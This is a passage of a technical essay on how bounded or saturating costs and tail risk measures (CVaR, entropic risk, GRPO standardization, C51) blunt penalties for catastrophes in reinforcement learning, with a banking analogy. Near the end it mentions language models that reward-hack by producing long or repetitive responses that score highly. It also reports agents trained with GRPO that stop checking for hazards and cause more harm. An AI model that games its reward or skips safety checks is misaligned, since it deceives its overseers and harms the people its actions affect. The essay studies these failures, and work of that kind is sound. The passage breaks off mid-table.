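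A smooth cost that levels off has the same effect more gradually, because of its curvature. Where a cost curve gets steeper, a step away from the target adds more cost than an equal step towards it removes, so a gamble's average cost is higher than the cost of its average outcome. Where the curve flattens, the gamble's average cost is lower than that of its average outcome. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) gives the standard economic version of this result, which is that people who maximize expected utility are averse to risk exactly when their utility curve is concave (bends downwards). A cost is the negative of a utility, so a risk-averse agent needs a cost curve that bends upwards.

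The second derivative of PILCO's cost, 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²), is

(1/σ²)(1 − d²/σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²)

The cost's second derivative is positive when d is below σ and negative when d is above it. At a distance of 0.5σ, the cost is 0.12, and an equal chance of 0 or σ has an average cost of 0.20, so the agent declines the gamble. At 3σ, the cost is 0.989, and an equal chance of 2σ or 4σ has an average cost of 0.932, so the agent gambles.

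### Gambling as exploration

Deisenroth and colleagues wanted this behaviour. PILCO predicts a bell-shaped distribution of future states and calculates the mean cost over it. In one dimension, with a mean distance m from the target and a standard deviation s, their formula becomes

mean cost = 1 − exp(−m²/(2(σ² + s²))) / √(1 + s²/σ²)

| Mean distance from target | Narrow prediction, s = 0.5σ | Wide prediction, s = 2σ |
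|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 3σ | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Far from the target, a wide prediction has a lower cost than a narrow one because part of it reaches the low-cost region. Early in learning, predictions are wide mostly because the program has learned little about how the machine behaves. PILCO therefore tries unfamiliar states, learns from them, and makes narrower predictions next time. Near the target, narrow predictions have the lower cost, so PILCO stays with familiar states.

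The gamble is worthwhile here because it provides information. But the formula depends only on the width of the prediction, so it gives a truly random outcome as much weight as one the program could learn to predict.

Other evidence suggests that seeking risk can help a learner explore. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) found that, in a one-dimensional test problem, risk-averse updates always narrowed the range of behaviour the learner tried, which may make it settle on a policy too early. Risk-seeking updates could widen the range.

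However, a cost that levels off does not reliably make an agent explore. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021), which describes a successor to PILCO, compared a wide and a narrow cost curve on the task of swinging up a pendulum on a cart. The program learned worse with the narrow curve, even though that curve is flat over more of the space. It usually learned to swing the pendulum up in a single oscillation with the wide curve, but never with the narrow one.

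*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) tested planners that minimize average predicted cost, as PILCO does, on a pendulum task with sparse rewards. These planners succeeded when movement carried no penalty, but left the pendulum hanging when the penalty was large enough. A planner that assumed the pendulum would behave as favourably as the planner's uncertainty allowed solved the task reliably. This kind of optimism applies only to what the agent can still learn, and it doesn't require a cost that levels off.

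### Tail weighting does not cure it

Suppose a drone has drifted 3 metres from its flight path, σ is 1 metre, and the harm is proportional to the distance. The drone can stay where it is or try a manoeuvre that has a 97% chance of bringing it to 1 metre from the path and a 3% chance of sending it 100 metres away.

| | Stay | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 3 m | 3.97 m |
| CVaR of distance at 5% | 3 m | 60.4 m |
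| Mean saturating cost | 0.989 | 0.412 |
| CVaR of saturating cost at 5% | 0.989 | 0.757 |

The manoeuvre is worse under both the mean and CVaR when outcomes are measured by distance, but better under both when they are measured by the saturating cost. This is because going from 3 metres to 100 adds only 0.011 to the drone's cost, while returning to 1 metre removes 0.595.

CVaR makes the drone more careful. With the saturating cost, the highest acceptable chance of ending up 100 metres away is 98% under the mean and 4.9% under CVaR. But if the cost were the true distance, the limits would be 2.0% and 0.10%, so under either objective the drone accepts about 49 times as much risk as it should.

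Even the limit of 4.9% depends on how often the drone drifts. Suppose it drifts to 3 metres on only 4% of flights and otherwise stays on its path, where its cost is zero. If the designer applies CVaR to whole flights, every flight with a drift falls within the worst 5%, where CVaR is a plain average. The drone then accepts a 98% chance of the worse outcome, as it would under the mean. For example, a manoeuvre with equal chances of 1 metre and 100 metres lowers the CVaR from 0.79 to 0.56. Applying CVaR separately at every step, as in Mortensen and Talebi's method, would bring the limit back to 4.9%.

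*Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* reports a more general result, which Chew, Karni and Safra proved in 1987. It concerns people who rank outcomes from worst to best and weight them by rank before averaging. If their utility curve is not concave, no choice of weights makes them averse to every gamble that adds spread without changing the mean. The theorem assumes that every outcome has some weight, but CVaR gives none to outcomes outside the tail. CVaR is therefore a limiting case, though the drone example shows that it has the same weakness.

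Curvature doesn't change the choices of an agent that judges options by a quantile or by the worst case, because both depend only on the order of outcomes. With either penalty, the agent accepts the manoeuvre if it uses the 5% quantile and rejects it if it uses the worst case.

### Entropic risk also fails far from the target

Entropic risk looks like a better remedy, because minimizing it is the same as minimizing the mean of exp(β × cost), and the exponential bends the cost curve upwards. We can check whether it bends the curve enough by dividing the second derivative by the first. This is the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, applied to a cost. Writing c for the saturating cost, the ratio for exp(βc) is βc′ + c″/c′, which works out as

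β(d/σ²)exp(−d²/2σ²) + 1/d − d/σ²

The agent avoids small gambles where this expression is positive and seeks them where it is negative. Only the first term contains β, and it shrinks towards zero as d increases, while the last term becomes ever more negative. So for every β there is a distance beyond which the agent seeks risk.

| β | Distance beyond which the agent seeks small gambles |
|---|---|
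| Close to 0 | σ |
| 10 | 2.25σ |
| 100 | 3.07σ |
| 1,000 | 3.74σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26σ |

Multiplying the β in the second-to-last row by 1,000 moves the boundary by only about 1.5σ. These values assume a cost with a ceiling of 1. With a ceiling of 10, each β would be a tenth as large.

With β = 10, the drone at 3 metres still accepts an 89% chance of ending up 100 metres away. It rejects the 3% chance only if β is about 316 or more. But at β = 316, a drone that has drifted 5 metres will accept a 99.9% chance of the worse outcome for a 0.1% chance of getting back to 1 metre.

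### Traders who stop caring about larger losses

Banks face a similar problem with traders. A trader who ruins the bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation but does not have to repay the money, so beyond some point, larger losses make little difference to the trader. Shareholders' losses are also limited, because they can lose only what they invested.

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, asked whether a bank can restrain such a trader by limiting value at risk or expected shortfall (another name for CVaR). They call a utility function risk-seeking in the left tail if, for large losses, the trader's displeasure grows more slowly than the loss raised to some power below 1, such as 1/2. Limited liability is an extreme case, in which the displeasure stops growing.

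Their theorem makes three assumptions about the market:

- It is complete, so the trader can buy or sell any payoff that depends on the final state of the market.
- No single state has a positive probability of its own, so the trader can choose events as unlikely as they like.
- For some unlikely events, the price of insurance is as many times the probability as one cares to name.

The standard Black–Scholes model of option prices meets these conditions if the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate. When these conditions hold, the trader can get as close as they like to the highest value of their utility function, with or without the limit.

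The proof uses a contract that earns a steady gain except in one very unlikely event, when it causes an enormous loss. In our example, the gain is 100, and the bank requires a CVaR of at most 50 at α = 5%. We measure the trader's displeasure by the square root of the loss. The last column uses the square of the loss, for a risk manager whose displeasure grows more than proportionally with the loss.

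| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | CVaR at 5% | Trader's mean displeasure | Manager's mean displeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 650 | 50 | 0.25 | 4,225 |
| 0.1% | 7,400 | 50 | 0.09 | 54,760 |
| 0.001% | 749,900 | 50 | 0.009 | about 5.6 million |

All three contracts just meet the limit. The trader minds the loss less as it becomes larger and rarer, whereas the manager minds it more.

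The trader pays for the steady gain by, in effect, selling insurance against the unlikely event. Ignoring interest, we calculate that the contract costs nothing up front if the price of this insurance is 13.3 times the probability of the event. If the price is at least 20 times the probability, the trader can make the steady gain as large as they like. Twenty is 1/α, the most by which CVaR can multiply a probability, so selling insurance above that price looks safe even under CVaR. A limit on the 5% quantile is even easier to get around, because it ignores any event with a probability below 5%.

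### A second utility function, and other limits

Armstrong and Brigo propose that the bank set its limit using a second, concave utility function. The manager's squared loss is one example, and any power of the loss above 1 can work, as long as insurance against unlikely events is not too overpriced. This condition always holds in the Black–Scholes market. The bank's limit then rules out any series of contracts that raises the trader's expected utility without bound, because the same series lowers the manager's expected utility without bound.

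Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that complete markets are an idealization. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2019) extends their analysis to incomplete markets and traces the problem to positive homogeneity, which means that doubling a position doubles its measured risk. If a position costs nothing, can make money and has a measured risk of zero or less, the trader can therefore scale it up without limit.

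They looked for such positions among options on the S&P 500 share index over five days in February 2014, allowing for the gap between buying and selling prices. Under both of their share-price models, such positions existed on all five days for CVaR at 1%. In a market with normally distributed returns, however, such positions would require unrealistically high returns. So whether the limit works depends heavily on the market and on the bank's probability model.

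*Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) concludes that the worst-case risk measure is the only positively homogeneous one that rules out such positions in every market without true arbitrage (a chance of profit at no cost or risk). It also describes this measure as infeasible in practice.

In *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025) show that a best portfolio exists in every arbitrage-free market with finitely many assets if either the trader's utility or the bank's risk measure is sensitive to large losses. If neither is, there is some market where the trader can exploit that insensitivity and no best portfolio exists. A risk measure is sensitive to large losses if scaling up any position that could lose money eventually makes its measured risk positive. Entropic risk meets this condition, but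 value at risk and CVaR do not.

The 2017 theorem covers only a limit on the portfolio's final value. A limit that the bank checks continuously can restrain a trader who deals only in a stock and cash. At each moment, the bank projects the loss over a short period, such as the next 30 days, assuming the position stays the same. Limiting this projected loss caps how much stock the trader can hold. The trader then can't reproduce the extreme contract, because doing so through ordinary trades can require enormous holdings shortly before it expires.

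The limit works unless the stock's average return above the interest rate is very high relative to its volatility. For value at risk at 1% over 30 days, this ratio would have to reach 8.11, but for US shares between 1950 and 2015 it was 0.42. If the trader can buy options at Black–Scholes prices, however, the limit no longer works. The trader holds an option that comfortably meets the limit and replaces it with a new one whenever it comes close to breaching the limit.

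### True losses and bounded costs

Changing the risk measure can help with the trader because the bank calculates its limit from true losses, even though the trader's own utility flattens. Entropic risk restrains the trader by applying exponential weights to the full loss, but for the drone it applies them to a cost that never exceeds 1.

An agent trained on a tail measure of a bounded cost has no separate limit on true losses. If the bank also capped losses at 100 before calculating its limit, the contract with a 1% chance of a loss would have a CVaR of −60, which counts as a gain. The manager's mean squared loss would be 100, whether the true loss was 650 or 650 million. A CVaR limit on true losses requires the trader to make a disaster rarer as it gets larger, but with a bounded cost the disaster can grow without becoming rarer.

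The theorem does not imply that agents will find gambles as extreme as the trader's. A trader in a complete market can buy a contract designed to exploit the limit, but an agent can only choose among the gambles its environment offers.

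## What training sees when catastrophes score the same

The earlier calculations compared finished policies, but an agent in training has to find a good policy from sampled episodes. This is harder when many of its bad episodes have the same score.

### How a flat tail stops learning

A policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes, then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions from good episodes become more likely and actions from bad ones less likely. The CVaR version uses only the worst fraction α of the batch. In terms of costs, its estimate of the gradient is

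(1/αN) × sum of (cost − q) × (gradient of the log-probability of the episode's actions)

Here N is the number of episodes, q is the batch's cost quantile at tail fraction α, and the sum covers every episode whose cost is at least q. With 400 episodes and α = 5%, q is the 20th-highest cost. If the 20 worst episodes all have cost K, then q is also K, every difference in the sum is zero, and the policy does not change.

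*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) analyses this problem for CVaR, the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes. A policy has a "tail barrier" of width β if all outcomes in its worst fraction β have the same score. When β is larger than α, the CVaR gradient vanishes. If every catastrophe gets the same penalty K, CVaR stays at K as long as more than a fraction α of outcomes are catastrophes. A self-driving car that crashes on half its trips early in training therefore learns nothing from CVaR at 5%.

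A batch can contain fewer bad episodes than expected, in which case q falls below K and the policy does change. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening at least once in n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With a million steps, 400 episodes per batch, α = 5% and β = 25%, the probability of an escape is below one in ten million. Larger batches make it even lower.

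The bound is not very informative when the flat tail is only slightly wider than α. Suppose 6% of episodes end in a catastrophe that costs K and the rest cost nothing. We calculate that about one batch in six then contains fewer than 20 catastrophes, and the agent can learn from those batches. If only 4% of episodes end in catastrophe, nearly one batch in five still contains 20 or more by chance and produces no update, so the agent learns nothing from the batches with the most catastrophes.

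### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues observed such a stall in a small maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points, with no upper limit. The short path has a higher mean return than the long path but a worse CVaR at 5%.

An agent trained with a standard CVaR policy gradient first learned to avoid the guard. After about ten training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in the worst 5% of episodes in most batches. These episodes all had the same return, −32, so the gradient was zero. At one point, up to half the episodes in a batch reached the target by the long path, but these were never among the worst 5%, so they didn't influence the policy. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

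| Training method | Mean return | CVaR of return at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Method of Greenberg and colleagues | 2 | −7 |

Bounded penalties are one of several causes of flat tails. In this maze, the guard's fee is unbounded, and the flat tail comes from episodes in which the agent never reaches the goal. Removing the 32-point cap on step costs wouldn't help, because episodes stop after 160 steps and every failure would then lose 160 points. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes a similar task, where all episodes that reach neither the goal nor the danger have the same low return.

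Greenberg and colleagues begin training with α = 100%, which is the ordinary mean, and lower it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. The mean includes every episode, so the agent can learn from its successes even when the worst episodes all score the same. But on its own, this schedule led the agent to the short path, and by the time α was low, the agent no longer tried the long one. *Return Capping* (2025) warns more generally that a policy can get stuck at the solution that is best for the mean. Greenberg and colleagues avoided this by also making guard penalties more common during training, which requires some control over the environment.

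With a fixed penalty K, neither this remedy nor better use of the data can teach the agent which catastrophes are worse. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) speeds up learning by adding gradients of the tail quantiles, which draw on all the episodes. But when every outcome in the tail gets K, the tail quantiles all equal K too.

Researchers have also applied CVaR training to language models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe an earlier method that ranks a model's responses by reward and updates the model on the lowest-ranked ones. They instead train a second network to predict the threshold q. Under Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula, a predicted threshold below K would still let the model learn from catastrophes with a loss of K. But if the probability of a catastrophe exceeds α, training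 pushes the threshold up to K and the model can no longer learn from them.

Their reward also includes a penalty for departing from the original model, so two responses with the same harm score can receive different rewards. The difference depends on how far each response departs from the original model, which may have little to do with how harmful the response is.

### Group standardization as a hidden bound

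Language-model training can bound a penalty that the designer left unbounded. GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model attempt each task several times. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO compares the attempts in a group with each other instead of using a learned critic. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly GRPO encourages or discourages what the model did in that attempt.

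Suppose one of G attempts violates a safety rule and loses K, while the others all earn 0.

1. The mean reward is −K/G.
2. The standard deviation is K√(G − 1)/G.
3. The violation is K(G − 1)/G below the mean, so its standardized score is −√(G − 1).

The penalty K cancels out, so with G = 32 the violation scores −5.57 and every other attempt scores +0.18, whether K is 1 or 1,000. If the other rewards differ slightly, the scores approach these values as K grows. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they calculate the standard deviation, which changes the violation's limit to −(G − 1)/√G, or −5.48.

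GRPO can account for severity when a group contains violations of different severity, but this has an awkward side effect. The table shows our calculations for groups of 32 attempts in which every harmless attempt earns 0.

| Attempt | Only the mild violation occurs | Only the severe violation occurs | Both occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild violation, penalty 1 | −5.57 | | +0.17 |
| Severe violation, penalty 1,000 | | −5.57 | −5.57 |
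| Each harmless attempt | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.18 |

The severe violation pulls the group's mean reward down to about −31, so the mild one scores above average. GRPO then reinforces the mild violation almost as strongly as harmless behaviour. Comparisons between violations are also uncommon when violations are rare. If 1% of attempts contain a violation, 85% of the groups with any violation have exactly one.

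When every attempt in a group ends in a catastrophe and gets the same penalty, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as with a flat tail.

### Why a larger penalty may not make an agent check

Standardization shrinks large differences, but it also enlarges small ones. Suppose 8 of 32 attempts check for hazards before acting and earn 0.6, while the other 24 act directly and earn 0.9. If nothing goes wrong, the careful attempts score −1.73 after standardization and the direct ones +0.58. If one direct attempt causes an accident, the careful attempts can score at most +0.18, however large the penalty.

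With a 1% chance of an accident in each direct attempt, 79% of groups contain no accident. We calculate that even with an infinite penalty, the careful attempts have an average advantage of about −1.3 across all groups, so GRPO trains the agent to stop checking. Without standardization, a penalty of 30 would be enough to make checking the better choice on average. With this mix of attempts, no penalty, however large, makes GRPO favour checking unless the chance of an accident is at least about 8%.

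Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same cancellation with small rewards. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks with GRPO and gave them a bonus for predicting their next observation. Early in training, many groups contained only failures, and the bonus was a main source of differences within those groups. Training collapsed at bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the standardized scores were about the same size at all three. When Wang subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without the bonus.

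### The TAP study

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, tested how larger penalties affect language-model agents. Their SafeTask benchmark contains 1,295 office and software jobs, such as deleting outdated database tables. The requests are harmless, but on average 12.4% of episodes contain a hidden hazard. In one task, the "outdated" tables contain 1,126 price entries that exist nowhere else. The agent can discover this by checking, but each check lowers its reward.

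The reward for an episode is

R = T − D × H − λ × (number of calls) − c × (number of checks)

T is the share of the job completed, H is the share of items corrupted, and a call is any use of a tool, such as a command to delete a table. D, λ and c set the size of the penalties for harm, calls and checks. The general formula also has a penalty for achieving nothing, which is zero on SafeTask.

A catastrophe overrides the formula and fixes the reward R at −D whatever the agent does next, so the agent has no incentive to limit further damage. A language model chose D for each task, with values between 0.3 and 2.0 and a median of 0.70. In the database task, D is 0.70 and each call subtracts 0.05, so deleting all the tables and reporting the job finished scores 0.90 without the hazard and −0.70 with it.

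Dong and colleagues kept only tasks in which acting directly has a higher mean reward than the best safe approach, by 0.03 to 0.30, so training on the mean should make the agents less careful. Increasing the penalty is a more informative test. In a task with the median penalty and a typical 8% hazard rate, multiplying the penalty by 8 lowers the mean reward for acting directly by about 0.39. This is more than the largest gap, so without standardization the safe approach would then have the higher mean.

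The table shows the percentage of episodes with a hazard that ended in harm.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

All three models were more harmful after GRPO training than before it, even with penalties eight times as large. This is consistent with the cancellation, but the agents also had few careful attempts to learn from, since before training they avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of the episodes with a hazard.

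TAP, which Dong and colleagues propose, did better despite the same shortage. It standardizes the rewards as GRPO does, then applies exponential weights, as in entropic risk, so that the worst attempts in a group dominate the update. The agents still completed 94% to 99% of the jobs without a hazard. On a second benchmark, which covers unauthorized actions, TAP lowered the harm rate for Qwen3-8B from 31.2% to zero, while GRPO raised it to 86.3%.

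The models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single training run except TAP's 66.5%, which is the average of three runs. The gain for OLMo-3-7B is only 3.2 points on about 750 episodes with a hazard, so it could be due to chance, but the other two gains are much larger. Even after TAP training, most SafeTask episodes with a hazard ended in harm.

### Exponential weights on bounded scores

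TAP calculates its weights from the standardized scores, so the weights are bounded too. It gives an attempt with standardized score z a weight proportional to exp(−2z), scaled so that the group's weights add up to 1. The attempt's final score is 1 − G × weight, where G is the number of attempts in the group. When one of 32 otherwise equal attempts is a violation, it scores −31 and the others score about +1, whatever the penalty. If violations with penalties of 1 and 1,000 occur in the same group, the milder one and the harmless attempts all score about +1.

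Rare hazards are a problem for TAP as well. In the example with 8 careful and 24 direct attempts, the careful attempts score −2.9 when nothing goes wrong, because they are the worst in the group. When an accident happens, they score at most +1. We calculate that with this mix TAP also trains the agent to stop checking, whatever the size of the penalty, if the chance of an accident is below about 5.5%. Dong and colleagues avoided a shortage of hazards on their other two benchmarks by putting hazards in 40% of training episodes and reweighting the episodes to match a rate of 10%.

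Standardizing rewards before applying the exponential weights keeps the degree of caution constant within a group, but discards the size of the penalty. Without standardization, the differences in reward shrink as a model's attempts become more alike, so the weights become nearly equal and training drifts back towards the mean. Applying the weights to raw rewards gave harm rates of 71.9%, 90.8% and 99.6% for the three models, all worse than TAP.

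The harm rate can't show this loss because, on SafeTask, an episode with one corrupted item counts the same as one with an irreversible catastrophe. TAP made harm less frequent, but the study did not test whether it made the remaining harm less severe.

### Fixed return ranges

Some methods learn the whole distribution of returns rather than only its mean, which makes tail measures easy to calculate. But the way they store the distribution can cut off its tail. The best-known early example is C51, from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. It assigns probabilities to 51 evenly spaced returns. For Atari games, the researchers set the range from −10 to 10 after testing it on five games. They still chose actions by mean return.

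C51's standard update moves any return outside the range to the nearest end, then splits each return's probability between the two nearest of the 51 values. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this split preserves the mean if all returns lie within the range. But a return of −1,000 becomes −10, the bottom of the range, even if the designer never clipped a reward. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) still uses this update.

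C51 can shrink the penalty for a catastrophe more than clipping the return once would. It estimates the return at each step from its estimate for the next step, so it clips the loss where the catastrophe happens and then discounts what remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 1,000 that is 100 steps ahead should count as 366 now. Clipping 366 at 10 would leave 10, but we calculate that C51 leaves only 3.7.

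A wider range creates a different error. If the 51 values run from −1,000 to 1,000, they are 40 apart, so C51 represents a certain loss of 1 as a 2.5% chance of losing 40. The mean is correct, but CVaR at 5% is 20 instead of 1. More values would reduce the error but require more computation. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that designers often have to readjust C51's range for tasks with rewards of a different size.

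In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) removed the fixed range by learning the quantiles, which can take any value. They also studied risk-averse agents on Atari games. Their method extends DQN (Mnih and colleagues), which usually trains on clipped rewards, so these agents were probably trained on clipped rewards too. If so, the results show how the agents handled the risk of earning rewards less often, but not how they would respond to losses of very different sizes.

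Removing the fixed range does not prevent a flat tail either. When Greenberg and colleagues trained a related quantile method on CVaR in the Guarded Maze, it got stuck at a return of −32, as the policy gradient had.

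## When one bounded penalty is enough

The problems described so far arise because agents sometimes cause catastrophes. If an agent can always avoid them, and the penalty is large enough to make avoiding them the best policy, no catastrophe happens and severity doesn't matter. This is the best argument for a single bounded penalty. Designers also have practical reasons for bounding penalties, and economists have studied another reason, which is that without a bound, a remote chance of an enormous loss can dominate every decision.

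### Catastrophes the agent can avoid

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large the penalty has to be. In one of their examples, a car approaching a pedestrian above a certain speed can't stop in time, so the collision becomes unavoidable some steps before it happens. An action is unsafe if it leads to a collision or to a state from which a collision is unavoidable. Let H be the largest number of steps from an unsafe action to the collision. For the car, this is roughly the time it takes to stop.

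The derivation assumes that chance plays no part and that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every step.

1. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max for H steps and then loses C forever. With a discount factor γ, this is worth at most (r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ)/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least r_min per step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ).
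3. The safe action is certain to be better if the second value is larger than the first, which gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

(Thomas and colleagues start counting H one step later, from the state that the unsafe action leads to, so their published condition is short by one factor of γ.)

Losing C at every step forever equals a single terminal penalty of K = C/(1 − γ). The table shows our calculations for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99.

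| H | Smallest sufficient C | Equivalent terminal penalty K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

In the first row, the agent can earn at most 9.6 before the crash, and a penalty of 10.6 ten steps ahead is discounted to 9.6.

Above this threshold, a larger penalty doesn't change the best policy, because the agent never incurs the penalty. The best policy would stay the same even if the designer replaced a penalty of 11 with true losses of 1,000 for one kind of collision and a million for another. But a penalty of 11 is far too small if H is 100, so a limit that a designer chose to keep training stable may be below the threshold.

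The result describes the best policy, which an agent in training hasn't found yet. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. Their agents had far fewer violations than agents trained with several other methods and earned comparable rewards, but the severity of the remaining violations still matters.

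The theoretical guarantee allows for an imperfect model of the environment if the agent plans for the worst of the model's predicted outcomes and the true outcome is always among them. In the experiments, the agents averaged over the predictions instead, because planning for the worst seemed too cautious and hindered exploration. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover these agents.

The assumption about chance is the most likely to fail. Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail and cause a crash on one trip in a million, whatever the car does. A fixed penalty, however large, is the same at any speed, so it creates no incentive to drive more slowly and make the crash less harmful.

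### Risks the agent cannot avoid

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a sufficient penalty for environments that involve chance. Their episodes end either in a goal or in an unsafe state, and they don't discount rewards. They define a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in any unsafe state. The penalty that achieves this depends on two properties of the environment:

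- The diameter is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and policies.
- The controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the starting state where their chances of ending safely differ most. The controllability is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

Read literally, the second definition gives zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so we count only pairs that differ in safety. The Minmax penalty, written as a reward, is then

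min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × diameter/controllability }

The reasoning is similar to that for the avoidable case. If ordinary rewards range from R_min ≤ 0 to R_max ≥ 0, a less safe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × diameter from them. From at least one starting state, its chance of ending in an unsafe state is higher by at least the controllability. If the penalty times that difference exceeds the largest possible gain, the less safe policy can't be the best.

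The drone has a 0.3% chance of crashing over the river and a 0.1% chance over the motorway, a difference of 0.002. If a flight takes at most 100 steps and ordinary rewards range from −0.1 to 0, the penalty has to exceed 10/0.002 = 5,000. If the chances differed by only 0.0002, it would have to exceed 50,000.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state the converse, that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy whatever the other rewards are. This claim is too strong. If a goal worth 1 and an unsafe state are both one step away, and ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1, the formula gives a penalty of 1. But the agent would choose the goal even with no penalty.

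One study tested penalties of up to 5 for entering lava in a small grid world. The agent started next to the lava and had to reach a goal without entering it, but a quarter of the time a random move replaced the one it chose. With small penalties the agent settled on unsafe policies, and with large ones it took longer to learn. The study therefore has the agent estimate the penalty during training from the highest and lowest returns it predicts.

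In a harder version of a Safety Gym task, where a collision ends the episode, the agent failed much less often with this estimate than with a fixed penalty of 1, but it also earned lower returns.

However, their definition of a safe policy adds up the probabilities of all unsafe states, regardless of severity. For the drone, the "safe" policy is to fly over the motorway, because the total chance of a crash is lower there, even though the mean true loss is 33 times as high as on the river route. A penalty above the Minmax threshold guarantees this choice, whereas with a smaller penalty, some other reward might lead the drone to choose the river.

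A penalty this large also rules out sensible trade-offs, because the agent will give up any amount of ordinary reward to reduce the chance of an unsafe outcome even slightly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse and that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby.

### Stable training and simple labels

Very large penalties can also make training unstable, which was one reason for clipping rewards in Atari games. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem in methods that adjust a cost's weight to keep the cost below a limit. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit, so if the agent is slow to learn the required behaviour, the weight can become so large that each update changes the policy drastically.

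One way to stabilize training is to rescale the weights on the reward and all the costs so that they add up to 1. This limits the updates without capping the cost of any outcome, so stable training doesn't always require compressing the costs.

The argument for yes/no costs is harder to answer. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. With fixed penalties, only two of 49 combinations of weights worked well. When a third requirement, about running out of energy, was added, none of 343 combinations did.

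If the cost is 1 when the agent is in lava and 0 otherwise, its average is the share of time spent in lava. A designer can then set the limit at 1% without knowing the scale of the other rewards. With a cost in arbitrary units, the designer may first have to train an agent without the limit to see what values are typical.

The 1% limit is easy to interpret, but it applies to time steps, not episodes. An agent that enters the lava for one step in every 100-step episode meets the limit but has an accident in every episode. The limit also counts a second in shallow lava the same as a fatal fall.

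Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give another reason for yes/no labels. People find them more intuitive, and earlier research found that people's numerical ratings are less consistent. In the paper's method, an evaluator watches an episode in segments and marks a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point. Chirra and colleagues chose not to judge a segment by its number of unsafe states because that would make the labels less consistent.

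A segment with one brief lapse therefore gets the same label as one with a long series of serious violations. The training method can't recover the difference, because nobody recorded it. But inconsistent ratings can still be useful when outcomes differ enormously. An evaluator whose estimates are wrong by a factor of three would still rate a death as far worse than a scratched door.

### Bounded rewards in language models

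Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. With enough training, the language model can learn to produce bad responses that score highly, such as very long or repetitive ones. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that bounding the reward reduces this kind of reward hacking.

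The paper's most direct test capped the reward, for example by replacing every score above 5 with 5. Lower caps reduced reward hacking. The paper also proposes a method called PAR, which subtracts the score of a reference response from the reward and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

The table compares several versions of the reward. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's response to the response from the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length.

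| Reward | Ceiling | Floor | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No | No | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | Moving | Moving | 0.0% |
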